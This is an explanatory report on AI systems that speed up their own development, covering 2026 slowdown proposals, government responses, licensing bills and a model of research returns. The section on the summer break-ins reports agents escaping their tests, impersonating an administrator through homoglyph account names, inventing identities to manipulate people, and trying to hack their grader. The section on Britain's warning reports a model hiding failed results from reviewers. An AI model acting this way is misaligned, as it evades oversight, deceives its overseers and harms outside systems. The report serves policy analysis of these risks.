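Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June, two days after Trump signed the review order and eight days before the export order. The company claimed that AI was already speeding up its research and might eventually design its own successors, which could make it harder for people to keep control. Most of the new evidence came from inside the company. For example, its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

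Anthropic asked for the "option to slow or temporarily pause", and expected to use it only if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one company would mainly change which company was ahead. Fortune (2026) overstated this request when it described Anthropic as urging an industrywide pause.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company also hoped to brief lawmakers before they began hearing about self-improvement in earnest, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). In a policy essay later that month, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

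Three years earlier, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two colleagues had suggested an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect the most advanced AI projects and restrict their deployment. Anthropic wrote in June of a "global coordination mechanism" and noted that someone would have to decide what triggers a pause and what ends it, but it did not propose an institution to do so.

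No government appears to have taken up the idea that summer. Days after the export order, Goldstein (2026) wrote in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that the report was arguably more important than the order. He thought Anthropic had understated both the danger and the difficulty of controlling it.

### The employees' letter and the summer break-ins

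On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter carried weight mainly because its signatories could see the automation at work. It had no visible effect on federal policy. The review framework that agencies completed in August still applied only to models with strong hacking abilities.

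During the same months, developers and testers disclosed several cases of AI agents escaping their test environments. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counted three major incidents by early September. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. Some posed as an administrator by swapping a Latin letter in the account name for a nearly identical Cyrillic one. In another, agents that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing invented human identities and used them to try to manipulate people.

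The break-in at Hugging Face influenced the debate most. As Amodei describes it, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

These incidents showed that developers could lose control of the models they already had, which would matter more if AI capabilities began to grow faster. None of the incidents involved self-improvement, because the agents were not building better AI. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software like a person and obscures other important issues. One of those is surely whether the developer had contained and monitored its agents properly.

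Governments responded to the break-ins. The European Union investigated OpenAI and Anthropic, and Basu describes the White House accord of 29 September as the US government's response to the "most alarming run" of AI safety failures so far.

### Amodei's call in September

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, days after an Anthropic employee had resigned over safety concerns, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face break-in, which made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

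Several companies had described the acceleration, and METR had investigated the break-in, but the forecast of a takeover within a year was Amodei's own judgement.

He had seen little sense in the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 because models at that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. His plan was to start with outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinate among companies in democratic countries, and then coordinate with authoritarian governments.

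Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies joined the call within two days, including Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their support mattered because a slowdown would need their cooperation, but they could easily endorse a coordinated slowdown while waiting for someone else to start.

President Trump chose self-regulation. On the day the companies signed his accord, he promised not to "stifle" AI. The accord did not limit the speed of development. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make its commitments binding.

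During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the United States and China also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei later praised. A hotline could help the two governments manage another break-in, but neither would learn from it how fast the other's companies were automating their research unless they agreed to report that too.

### The November elections and public opinion

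Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, but mostly on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had decided few races but that strong legislation was now much more likely, though Trump would have to sign it. Calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington by the end of November, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

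The new Congress may therefore be more willing to regulate AI, but its members can't claim that voters elected them to stop self-improvement. Earlier polls suggest that many Americans would accept slower development:

| Pollster and date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | Whether to pause some large-scale AI research | 51% in favour, 25% against |
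| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Whether to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules | 80% for the rules, 9% for speed |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, companies should develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% said as quickly as possible |

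Gallup's respondents could choose "rules" without deciding how strict the rules should be, and its question combined AI safety with data security, which worries people for other reasons. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it had an interest in the result. None of the three questions concerned AI that builds its own successors, and all three polls came before the break-ins of 2026.

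### Britain's warning on 30 November

Burnham acted on a letter from his own government's experts. The AI Security Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and research director, Nate Burnikell, sent him the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 29 November. They warned that AI companies could hand over more of their research to AI just as people were becoming less able to monitor it. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes their conclusion that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. They considered this possible on the current course but said they were "highly uncertain".

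De Zoete and Burnikell used three kinds of evidence:

- **Company data.** Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.
- **An outside estimate.** METR used internal company data to estimate that models were improving about twice as fast as before because of AI's help, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026).
- **The institute's own tests.** OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. When the model checked transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of cases. It also suspected in 85% of runs that someone was testing it, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

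The next day Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" because of recursive self-improvement. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", under which people could always intervene in AI systems, developers would disclose risks and incidents, and independent experts would check their safeguards. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI and offered companies voluntary testing by the institute.

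He did not propose a licence, a waiting period or a limit on research. He said that waiting for the G20 summit in November 2027 would be too slow (Reuters, 2026, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The institute planned to publish proposed standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December.

Burnham was also dealing with a cyberattack that had just forced some Department for Work and Pensions services offline. He told the committee there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He ordered an urgent investigation and a review of every department's defences, and promised to pass a bill requiring providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. His response to self-improving AI was less concrete,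 consisting of negotiations and expert advice.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies' business

Some researchers suspect that companies warn about self-improvement because it is good for business. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said of Anthropic's June report, "I don’t think it’s a genuine call to slow down." Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes both and points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days earlier.

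The suspicion is reasonable, because telling investors that a product may soon be able to build its own successor also tells them that it is extremely valuable. A company can ask for a global pause without losing sales if it believes that nobody will agree to one. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulation that would benefit it.

But the warnings have also hurt Anthropic. Its statements about the dangers of Mythos Preview in April drew the attention of the officials who later restricted its models. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", a damaging reputation for the head of a company that wants to sell to the Trump administration. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which he called "very substantial" in such a close race. The delay was a real sacrifice, though Anthropic accepted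 it around the time of its stock market debut, when it no longer had to persuade investors to buy into the offering.

People with different interests have also reached similar conclusions. The AI Security Institute has no model to sell, although it relied partly on the companies' data. The resignation at Anthropic is harder to explain as marketing. The motives of the employees who signed the July letter are less clear, because many probably own shares in their employers and could gain from hype or lose from a slowdown.

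Giansiracusa also questioned the evidence, saying in June that the growing share of code written by AI showed that AI was helpful, but not that it had made "a great leap". This was a fair criticism of the code figures, and Anthropic had made part of it itself. The later data are harder to dismiss. AI led a quarter of Anthropic's research by August, and METR's estimate concerns the speed of progress, which is the point in dispute. The case for acceleration is now much stronger than it was in June, but the claim that people will lose control is still a forecast.

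He was equally sure that no slowdown would happen, because "Elon Musk would never slow down." Musk endorsed a slowdown three months later, though it is not yet clear whether he will carry it out.

### The fear of losing to China

For the Trump administration, rivalry with China is the main reason not to slow down. In May, Trump postponed his review order partly because he feared it would harm American competitiveness. In early October, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite the progress he and Xi had made at their meeting, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

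Goldstein thinks the American lead in AI depends mainly on better access to computing power, which China is determined to match. China has shown some interest in safeguards, but he thinks this is largely a way to weaken the American advantage. He also criticises Anthropic for not mentioning China when it discussed how to manage self-improving AI.

Amodei accepts much of this argument. He opposes a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants to keep export controls on China while seeking its cooperation on safety, and he believes companies in democratic countries could coordinate a slower pace without giving up the American lead. Anthropic similarly warned in its June report that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers used it to catch up.

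The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large the American lead is and how much of it the United States could safely give up. If the lead is a year, American companies could spend a few months on safety and still be ahead. If it is a few weeks, even a short delay would require an agreement with China. The China argument applies less to measures that take little time, such as requiring companies to report how much of their research they have automated. An official who opposes any slowdown could still want that information.

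### Why incidents lead to faster action than forecasts

| What officials learned in 2026 | Kind of evidence | Government response |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious software flaws (April) | Demonstrated ability | US order on voluntary review, eight weeks later |
| Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards (June) | Demonstration in a test | Binding US export order, one day later |
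| AI was speeding up Anthropic's research (June) | Company data and a forecast | None known |
| Over 1,100 AI company employees wanted tools to pace development (July) | Judgement of insiders | None known |
| AI agents had broken into outside systems (summer) | Incidents | EU investigation; voluntary White House accord |
| AI research might outrun human control (November) | Company data, tests and a forecast | British call for an international agreement, one day later |

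Governments acted sooner or more forcefully when someone could show them a specific danger, even if it had caused no harm. Amazon's bypass hurt nobody, yet it led to the table's only binding restriction on a model. These are only six cases, and other things influenced them, including the administration's earlier quarrels with Anthropic.

Legal powers explain part of the difference. Export controls let officials act on their worries about foreign spies, but an official fully convinced by Anthropic's June report had no similar power over the speed of research.

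Forecasts can still influence what governments do after an incident. Amodei used the Hugging Face break-in to argue for a plan that also covered self-improvement, and he might not have had that plan ready if people had not already been discussing self-improvement. But officials tend to address the incident that just happened. The White House accord is meant to stop unintended hacking, and a company could fully meet that aim while its models took over more of its research.

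This is a serious problem because self-improvement might cause no public incident until it is well advanced. The summer break-ins affected outside systems, so other people had a chance to notice them, but Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the takeover of the German wiki many months before it became public. If AI doubled the speed of a company's research, there would be no victim to complain, and the first thing outsiders noticed might be an unusually capable new model. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning also warn that developers have often used models internally without safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

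Governments could decide in advance which measurements should lead to action, rather than wait for an incident. OpenAI took a step in this direction when it classified GPT-6.2 Astra as its first model in the "High" category for AI self-improvement, but OpenAI defines that category itself. Burnham's speech suggests that measurements can get a government's attention, although the cyberattack may have made him more receptive.

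Such a system would need developers to measure the same things. Anthropic reports the share of its research that AI leads. OpenAI reports that its average researcher directs almost six eight-hour days of AI agent work each day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Both figures show rapid automation, but an official can't use them to tell which company is closer to self-improvement.

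## Proposals to require government approval for frontier models

Under a licensing system, a developer cannot release a model until an authority approves it. Few of the American proposals of 2026 would require this. Most would make developers test their models, report the results or give officials access, and would then allow the release unless someone intervened. None of the proposals had become law by early December 2026.

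### How a licence would work

Legislators who want to require licences for frontier models have to decide which companies must apply. They can set the threshold by training compute, company size or what the model can do. They also have to decide whether a company needs a licence to train a model, to use it internally or only to release it to the public.

The evidence an agency can review depends on whether it licenses training or release. An applicant for a release licence can submit test results and describe its safeguards and how it protects the weights from theft. An applicant for a training licence can offer only forecasts, results from earlier models and a plan for monitoring the run. The agency can test the model itself or rely on private evaluators, who may depend on developers for their income.

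Officials then compare the evidence with a standard. If the standard requires a model's benefits to outweigh its risks, officials have to estimate both. A rule that a model must add little to existing dangers is easier to apply, but it weakens each time another dangerous model reaches the market.

The law also has to specify whether an application is approved or rejected if the agency misses its deadline. With automatic rejection, an understaffed agency can hold up the whole industry without making a decision, while automatic approval makes the system closer to a review with a right to object. Approval can carry conditions, such as monitoring customers or reapplying after a major change. The agency needs grounds for suspending a licence, and the developer needs a hearing and a court to appeal to. An appeal that takes a year is of little use if the developer will have replaced the model by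 then.

### Aircraft, drugs and reactors

In his June essay, Amodei proposed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a template. The FAA certifies an aircraft's design before airlines carry passengers in it, and can ground the aircraft later. But aviation engineers have agreed tests and understand why wings fail, and manufacturers need approval to change a certified design. AI evaluators have no comparable tests, and customers can extend a model's abilities by connecting it to new tools. The FAA also requires permission for experimental flights, while an AI developer needs no permission to use an untested model internally.

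The US Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs before they reach the market, with a lighter rule for research than for sales. A company must submit its plan for human trials and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects, but it needs approval to sell the drug. Drug trials work because volunteers resemble future patients, but the worst harms from an AI model might come from a few skilled attackers, and a trial with ordinary users would not reveal them. Unlike a drug, an AI model could also help design its successor while awaiting approval.

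Nuclear licensing is the closest precedent for controlling internal use of AI, because an operator needs a licence to run a reactor whether or not it sells electricity. But a reactor stays in one place and inspectors can count its fuel, while a developer can copy a model's weights in minutes and may change an internal model every day. Licensing each version would therefore be unworkable. A more practical licence would cover the company's internal operations as a whole, with conditions on security and monitoring. Amodei thinks AI may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes, perhaps soon, and that governments might then need stricter rules than those he proposed in June.

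### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that use more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the first three worse. They would also publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of each report.

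A developer could release a model without waiting for that review, but Anthropic offered legislators several ways to let an agency "block or deter" unsafe models. The agency could act if a developer failed to publish the required documents, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then fine the developer, bar it from deploying more models until it fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

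Anthropic also listed safeguards against overreach by the agency. Under one, the agency could act only by suing the developer, and under another, it could not rely on its own assessment of the risk. If Congress adopted the second safeguard, officials who disagreed with a qualified evaluator's favourable report would have no ground for blocking the model.

The framework partly applies to internal use. Risk reports would have to cover internal models that are substantially riskier than those the company sells. It is less clear whether a ban on deploying further models would stop a company's own staff from using them, because Anthropic uses "deployment" for both internal and external use.

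### The FRONTIER Act

The Great American AI Act, a June draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would give CAISI a permanent legal basis, but Roll Call (2026) reports that it would write "voluntary standards" rather than approve models. In July the two representatives introduced a bill that turned one part of the draft into full legislative text, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

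The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would license auditors rather than developers. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the organisation would report on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, including those for internal use. The standard would be that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

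A developer can release a model without a favourable report. It must publish its own report on a new model by launch, but it need not wait for a reply. Large developers must also file a statement and pay a fee before they develop or operate a frontier model. The bill gives the department no ground for refusing a complete filing, so this requirement only resembles a licence.

The real power to stop a model is an emergency order. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has several steps:

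1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary finding, normally after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one.
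4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, with a new finding each time.

Courts could not review the order until it became final, except on constitutional claims. A developer could therefore lose the use of a model for 45 days before a judge considered whether the facts justified the order, whereas Lutnick restricted Anthropic for 18 days. But the Secretary would have to state what would end the order and answer any request to lift it within 14 days, a process that Lutnick's June letter did not include.

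The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not prevent another order like June's, because Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could argue that this is a different ground.

Of the detailed bills, the FRONTIER Act does the most to address self-improvement. An emergency order under the Act could stop a company from using a model in its research, and would also cover later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. That clause might not cover a successor if the restricted model had only written the successor's training code. As under California's law, faster research would count only if it could contribute to a catastrophe.

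The bill would indefinitely bar states from imposing new duties on developers related to outside audits. California has just enacted SB 813, under which a state agency will designate its own verification organisations to assess new frontier models, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The federal bill could override much of that law.

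### Other bills in Congress

U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would make a review like Trump's voluntary one compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A developer that didn't would have a week to withdraw the model and hand over access before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The NSA could offer only voluntary security guidance, so a developer that gave access on time could release its model on the 22nd day even if the tests had gone badly. The bill doesn't restrict developers' internal use of their models.

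Another Senate bill would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to models, but opponents blocked it in September. Such access amounts to a licence only if the board can refuse approval afterwards.

The Senate's most important negotiations involve Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models, and companies could challenge these decisions in federal court. Negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests. The reported blocking power covers release, so a developer could presumably keep using a blocked model itself.

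Two other proposals differ mainly in when officials would act. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their most advanced systems, and would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Its sponsors introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped, so they probably mean it to cover unreleased models. The 2025 bill by Hawley and Blumenthal would put evaluation first, with Energy Department tests for loss of control, "scheming behavior" and use by foreign adversaries, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

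A short plan from Representative Ro Khanna comes closest to a true licensing requirement. Semafor reports that Khanna called for certifying new models, creating a new federal agency, and imposing criminal penalties on companies. If models must be certified before release, the government could block one by not certifying it.

### Anthropic's leaked bill and Amodei's November outline

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It was also weaker than some of Anthropic's June options, under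 which a "significant" risk was enough to block a model and evaluators might need a licence.

The bill would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic had argued in June that Congress should do this only in exchange for a rigorous federal system. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The reported terms do not make clear whether a court could stop a developer's own use of a model.

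Amodei's November essay went further, calling for risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. It also proposed letting the government block risky training and requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, who could notice dangerous internal use long before a regulator received a report. The power to block training would affect self-improvement earlier than any rule on release, but it is still weaker than a licence because training continues if officials do nothing.

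| Proposal | Required before release | Who could stop a model | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | The developer's own tests | An agency, after a listed violation; perhaps only through a court | Risk reports cover it; a ban might not |
| FRONTIER Act | A report, published by launch | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Yes |
| Warner's bill | 21 days' access for the NSA | Nobody, if the developer gave access on time | No |
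| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Tests, by a body still in dispute | The government, subject to a court challenge | Not in the reported terms |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A working means of shutting down the model | Homeland Security, in an emergency | Probably |
| Khanna's plan | Certification | The certifying body | Not specified |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Outside evaluation | A court, at the government's request | Not specified |
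| Amodei's November outline | Risk assessment and outside testing | The government | Yes, including training |

### Why a compute threshold can miss powerful models

California's SB 53, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act all set their compute threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which could miss some frontier models. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less compute than that. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

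This would leave a large gap in the FRONTIER Act. Its emergency orders apply only to models above the threshold, so the Commerce Secretary would have no power under the bill over most of Anthropic's 2026 models, however dangerous they were. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic called 10<sup>26</sup> an "acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might fall below it.

The gap grows as algorithmic efficiency improves. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability fivefold each year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year and 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> the year after, which is below even the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. At that rate, lowering a threshold tenfold would offset less than a year and a half of improvement.

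The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it. The sponsors may have wanted to protect smaller companies as chips become cheaper and large training runs more common. That concern is sensible, but efficiency gains are a reason to keep lowering the threshold, which the department could not do.

### Spending, capability and loss as alternatives

| Measure | When officials can apply it | What it can miss |
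|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Powerful models trained efficiently |
| Company spending or revenue | Before training | Dangerous models from smaller developers |
| Pretraining loss | During training | Abilities gained in later training |
| Tested capability | Once there is a model to test | Abilities that the tests fail to reveal |

A spending threshold is easy to check from a company's accounts, and a developer can't escape it just by training more efficiently. Revenue is a poorer guide, but the FRONTIER Act counts a developer as "very large" only if it passes both a revenue test and a spending test. A company that spent $20 billion building AI for its own research and sold nothing would therefore avoid the verification duty, although it might be the clearest case of self-improvement outside public view. Anthropic's framework avoids this problem by requiring either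 high revenue or high spending.

A capability threshold is the most direct way to decide which models need approval. Warner's bill covers any model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security or public safety, or that someone could modify to do so. An expert board would work out what this means in practice. Such a rule could cover a dangerous model that was cheap to train while exempting a large harmless one. But officials can't test a model before it is trained, so capability is a poor trigger for a training licence.

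In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Lower loss means better prediction. Developers would agree not to go below certain levels until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thought this "much better than just compute", because greater efficiency accounts for much of the recent acceleration.

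Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in response but warned that they leave out reinforcement learning, in which models learn much of their skill at coding and science. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game the measure, for example by building a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text worse and so appear weaker than it was.

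The best design probably uses two thresholds. Developers would have to submit to testing if they exceeded a spending threshold or a low compute threshold, and what they may do with the model would depend on the results. A mistake in the first threshold would then subject a company to some unnecessary tests instead of blocking a harmless product.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Trump's adviser David Sacks used the term for Amodei's November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge could mean that large companies want strict rules, because they can afford compliance costs that would ruin a smaller rival, or that they want weak rules, which let them appear regulated without changing much.

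The existing bills give limited support to the first charge. The FRONTIER Act's verification duty would not apply to a start-up until it had spent $10 billion on AI. A true training licence would do more to protect established companies, because a newcomer would need the agency's approval before it had anything to sell.

The evidence for the second is better. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. The terms of Anthropic's leaked bill also fit this pattern. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute asked Senate leaders to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), also asked for more examination of models before both internal use and release.

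Companies will influence any such law because they know far more about their models than officials do. But the White House accord gives them more control than the FRONTIER Act would, which weakens Sacks's objection. Under the accord, each company designs its own safeguards and its own board receives the reports. Under the Act, a Commerce official would set minimum requirements and licensed outsiders would judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

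Those outsiders could also be captured by developers, who would choose and pay them. Anthropic's framework suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund and assigning highly rated ones at random. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to be independent and lets Commerce revoke their licences, but it also protects them from almost all lawsuits over models they assessed. That protection may be needed to recruit verifiers, but it gives them one less reason to be careful.

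### Weak tests and slower products

The value of a licence depends on the tests used to grant it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's legislative proposal for specifying how it would override state laws in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

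Detailed rules can draw effort away from the biggest risks. Amodei wrote in June that when Anthropic gave itself fixed lists of safety requirements, minor items were likely to take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. A company can rewrite its policy in weeks, but Congress would take much longer to amend a statute. This is a good reason to leave test methods to an agency, as the FRONTIER Act largely does.

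The default matters more when tests are too weak to show whether a model's release should be delayed. Under a licence, a model stays off the market while its safety is uncertain, which hurts the developer if the model is harmless. Under an emergency power, the model can be released despite the uncertainty, which hurts the public if it is dangerous. Officials could rarely prove that a catastrophe was imminent, so an emergency power would probably fail to stop some dangerous models. It would work best after a visible incident.

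Delaying releases can do harm. If a licence took years to get, as drug approval does, it would amount to a ban, because competitors would have replaced the model several times over. Delay can also deprive defenders of useful tools, as the June order did. Even some opponents of heavy regulation see a role for federal rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework could benefit both consumers and industry if it replaced the patchwork of state laws.

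A review as short as the one in Warner's bill would have little effect on customers if it ran while the developer was using the model internally, but it would not slow AI research. To slow self-improvement, a licence would have to stop staff from using a finished model, and developers would resist that far more strongly than a three-week wait before a launch.

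## How AI research speeds itself up, and where a rule could slow it

AI researchers look for better model designs, data and training methods. Each improvement they find raises algorithmic efficiency, which means the same computing power produces a more capable model. That model can do more of the research and help find the next improvement sooner. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that older technologies have similar feedback loops. For example, better chips run better tools for designing chips. They think AI may differ because models can replace people in a growing share of the work, and because a developer can use an improved model almost immediately.

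Such a loop always speeds up research somewhat, but progress keeps accelerating by itself only if the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Regulators could adjust to a developer that works twice as fast as before, but would find it much harder to keep up with one that gets faster every month.

### The inputs to AI research

| Input | What outsiders can see | What a government could limit |
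|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | Rough staff numbers | Foreign staff's access to models, as in the June order |
| AI agents doing research | Only what the developer discloses | Internal use of new models |
| Computing power for experiments | Chips and data centres, but not how a developer divides them | The share that goes to research |
| Computing power for training | Large runs, if the law requires reports | The size of a run |
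| Data | Very little | Little, since models can generate training data for coding and mathematics |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) found no public data on how much developers spend on running models for their own research. It cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. A legal threshold that counts the operations used to train one model would therefore miss most of the computing used to develop it.

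AI agents and experiments both run on chips, so a limit on a developer's total research computing would affect both. But the limit could not stop the remaining chips from becoming more productive as researchers find better methods.

### A model of accelerating progress

Economists often describe research with an equation based on work by Charles Jones in 1995:

dA/dt = c·R<sup>λ</sup>·A<sup>1−β</sup>

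Here A is the quality of the software, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is below 1, doubling their number less than doubles progress, for example because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves.

If R stays constant and β is positive, the growth rate of A falls over time. In fields such as agriculture and chipmaking, companies have had to keep adding researchers just to maintain the same rate of progress.

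If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, a developer that halves the computing power its models need can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. R then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. Researchers call r the "returns to research effort".

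If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.2. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 7% (a factor of 2<sup>0.1</sup>). After ten doublings, the software is about a thousand times better and is improving twice as fast as at the start.

With λ = 0.35 and β = 0.5, r is 0.7, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 10%. After ten doublings, the software improves at about a third of its original rate. Full automation still produces a great deal of progress in this case, but it slows down instead of accelerating.

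### Published estimates of r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three fields of AI research. Their central estimates, as reported by Chan and colleagues, range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration. But the 90% ranges are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last is entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, and calculate that progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

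| Assumptions | r | Change in growth rate per doubling of A | Growth rate after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.35, β = 0.5 | 0.7 | 10% lower | About a third of the original |
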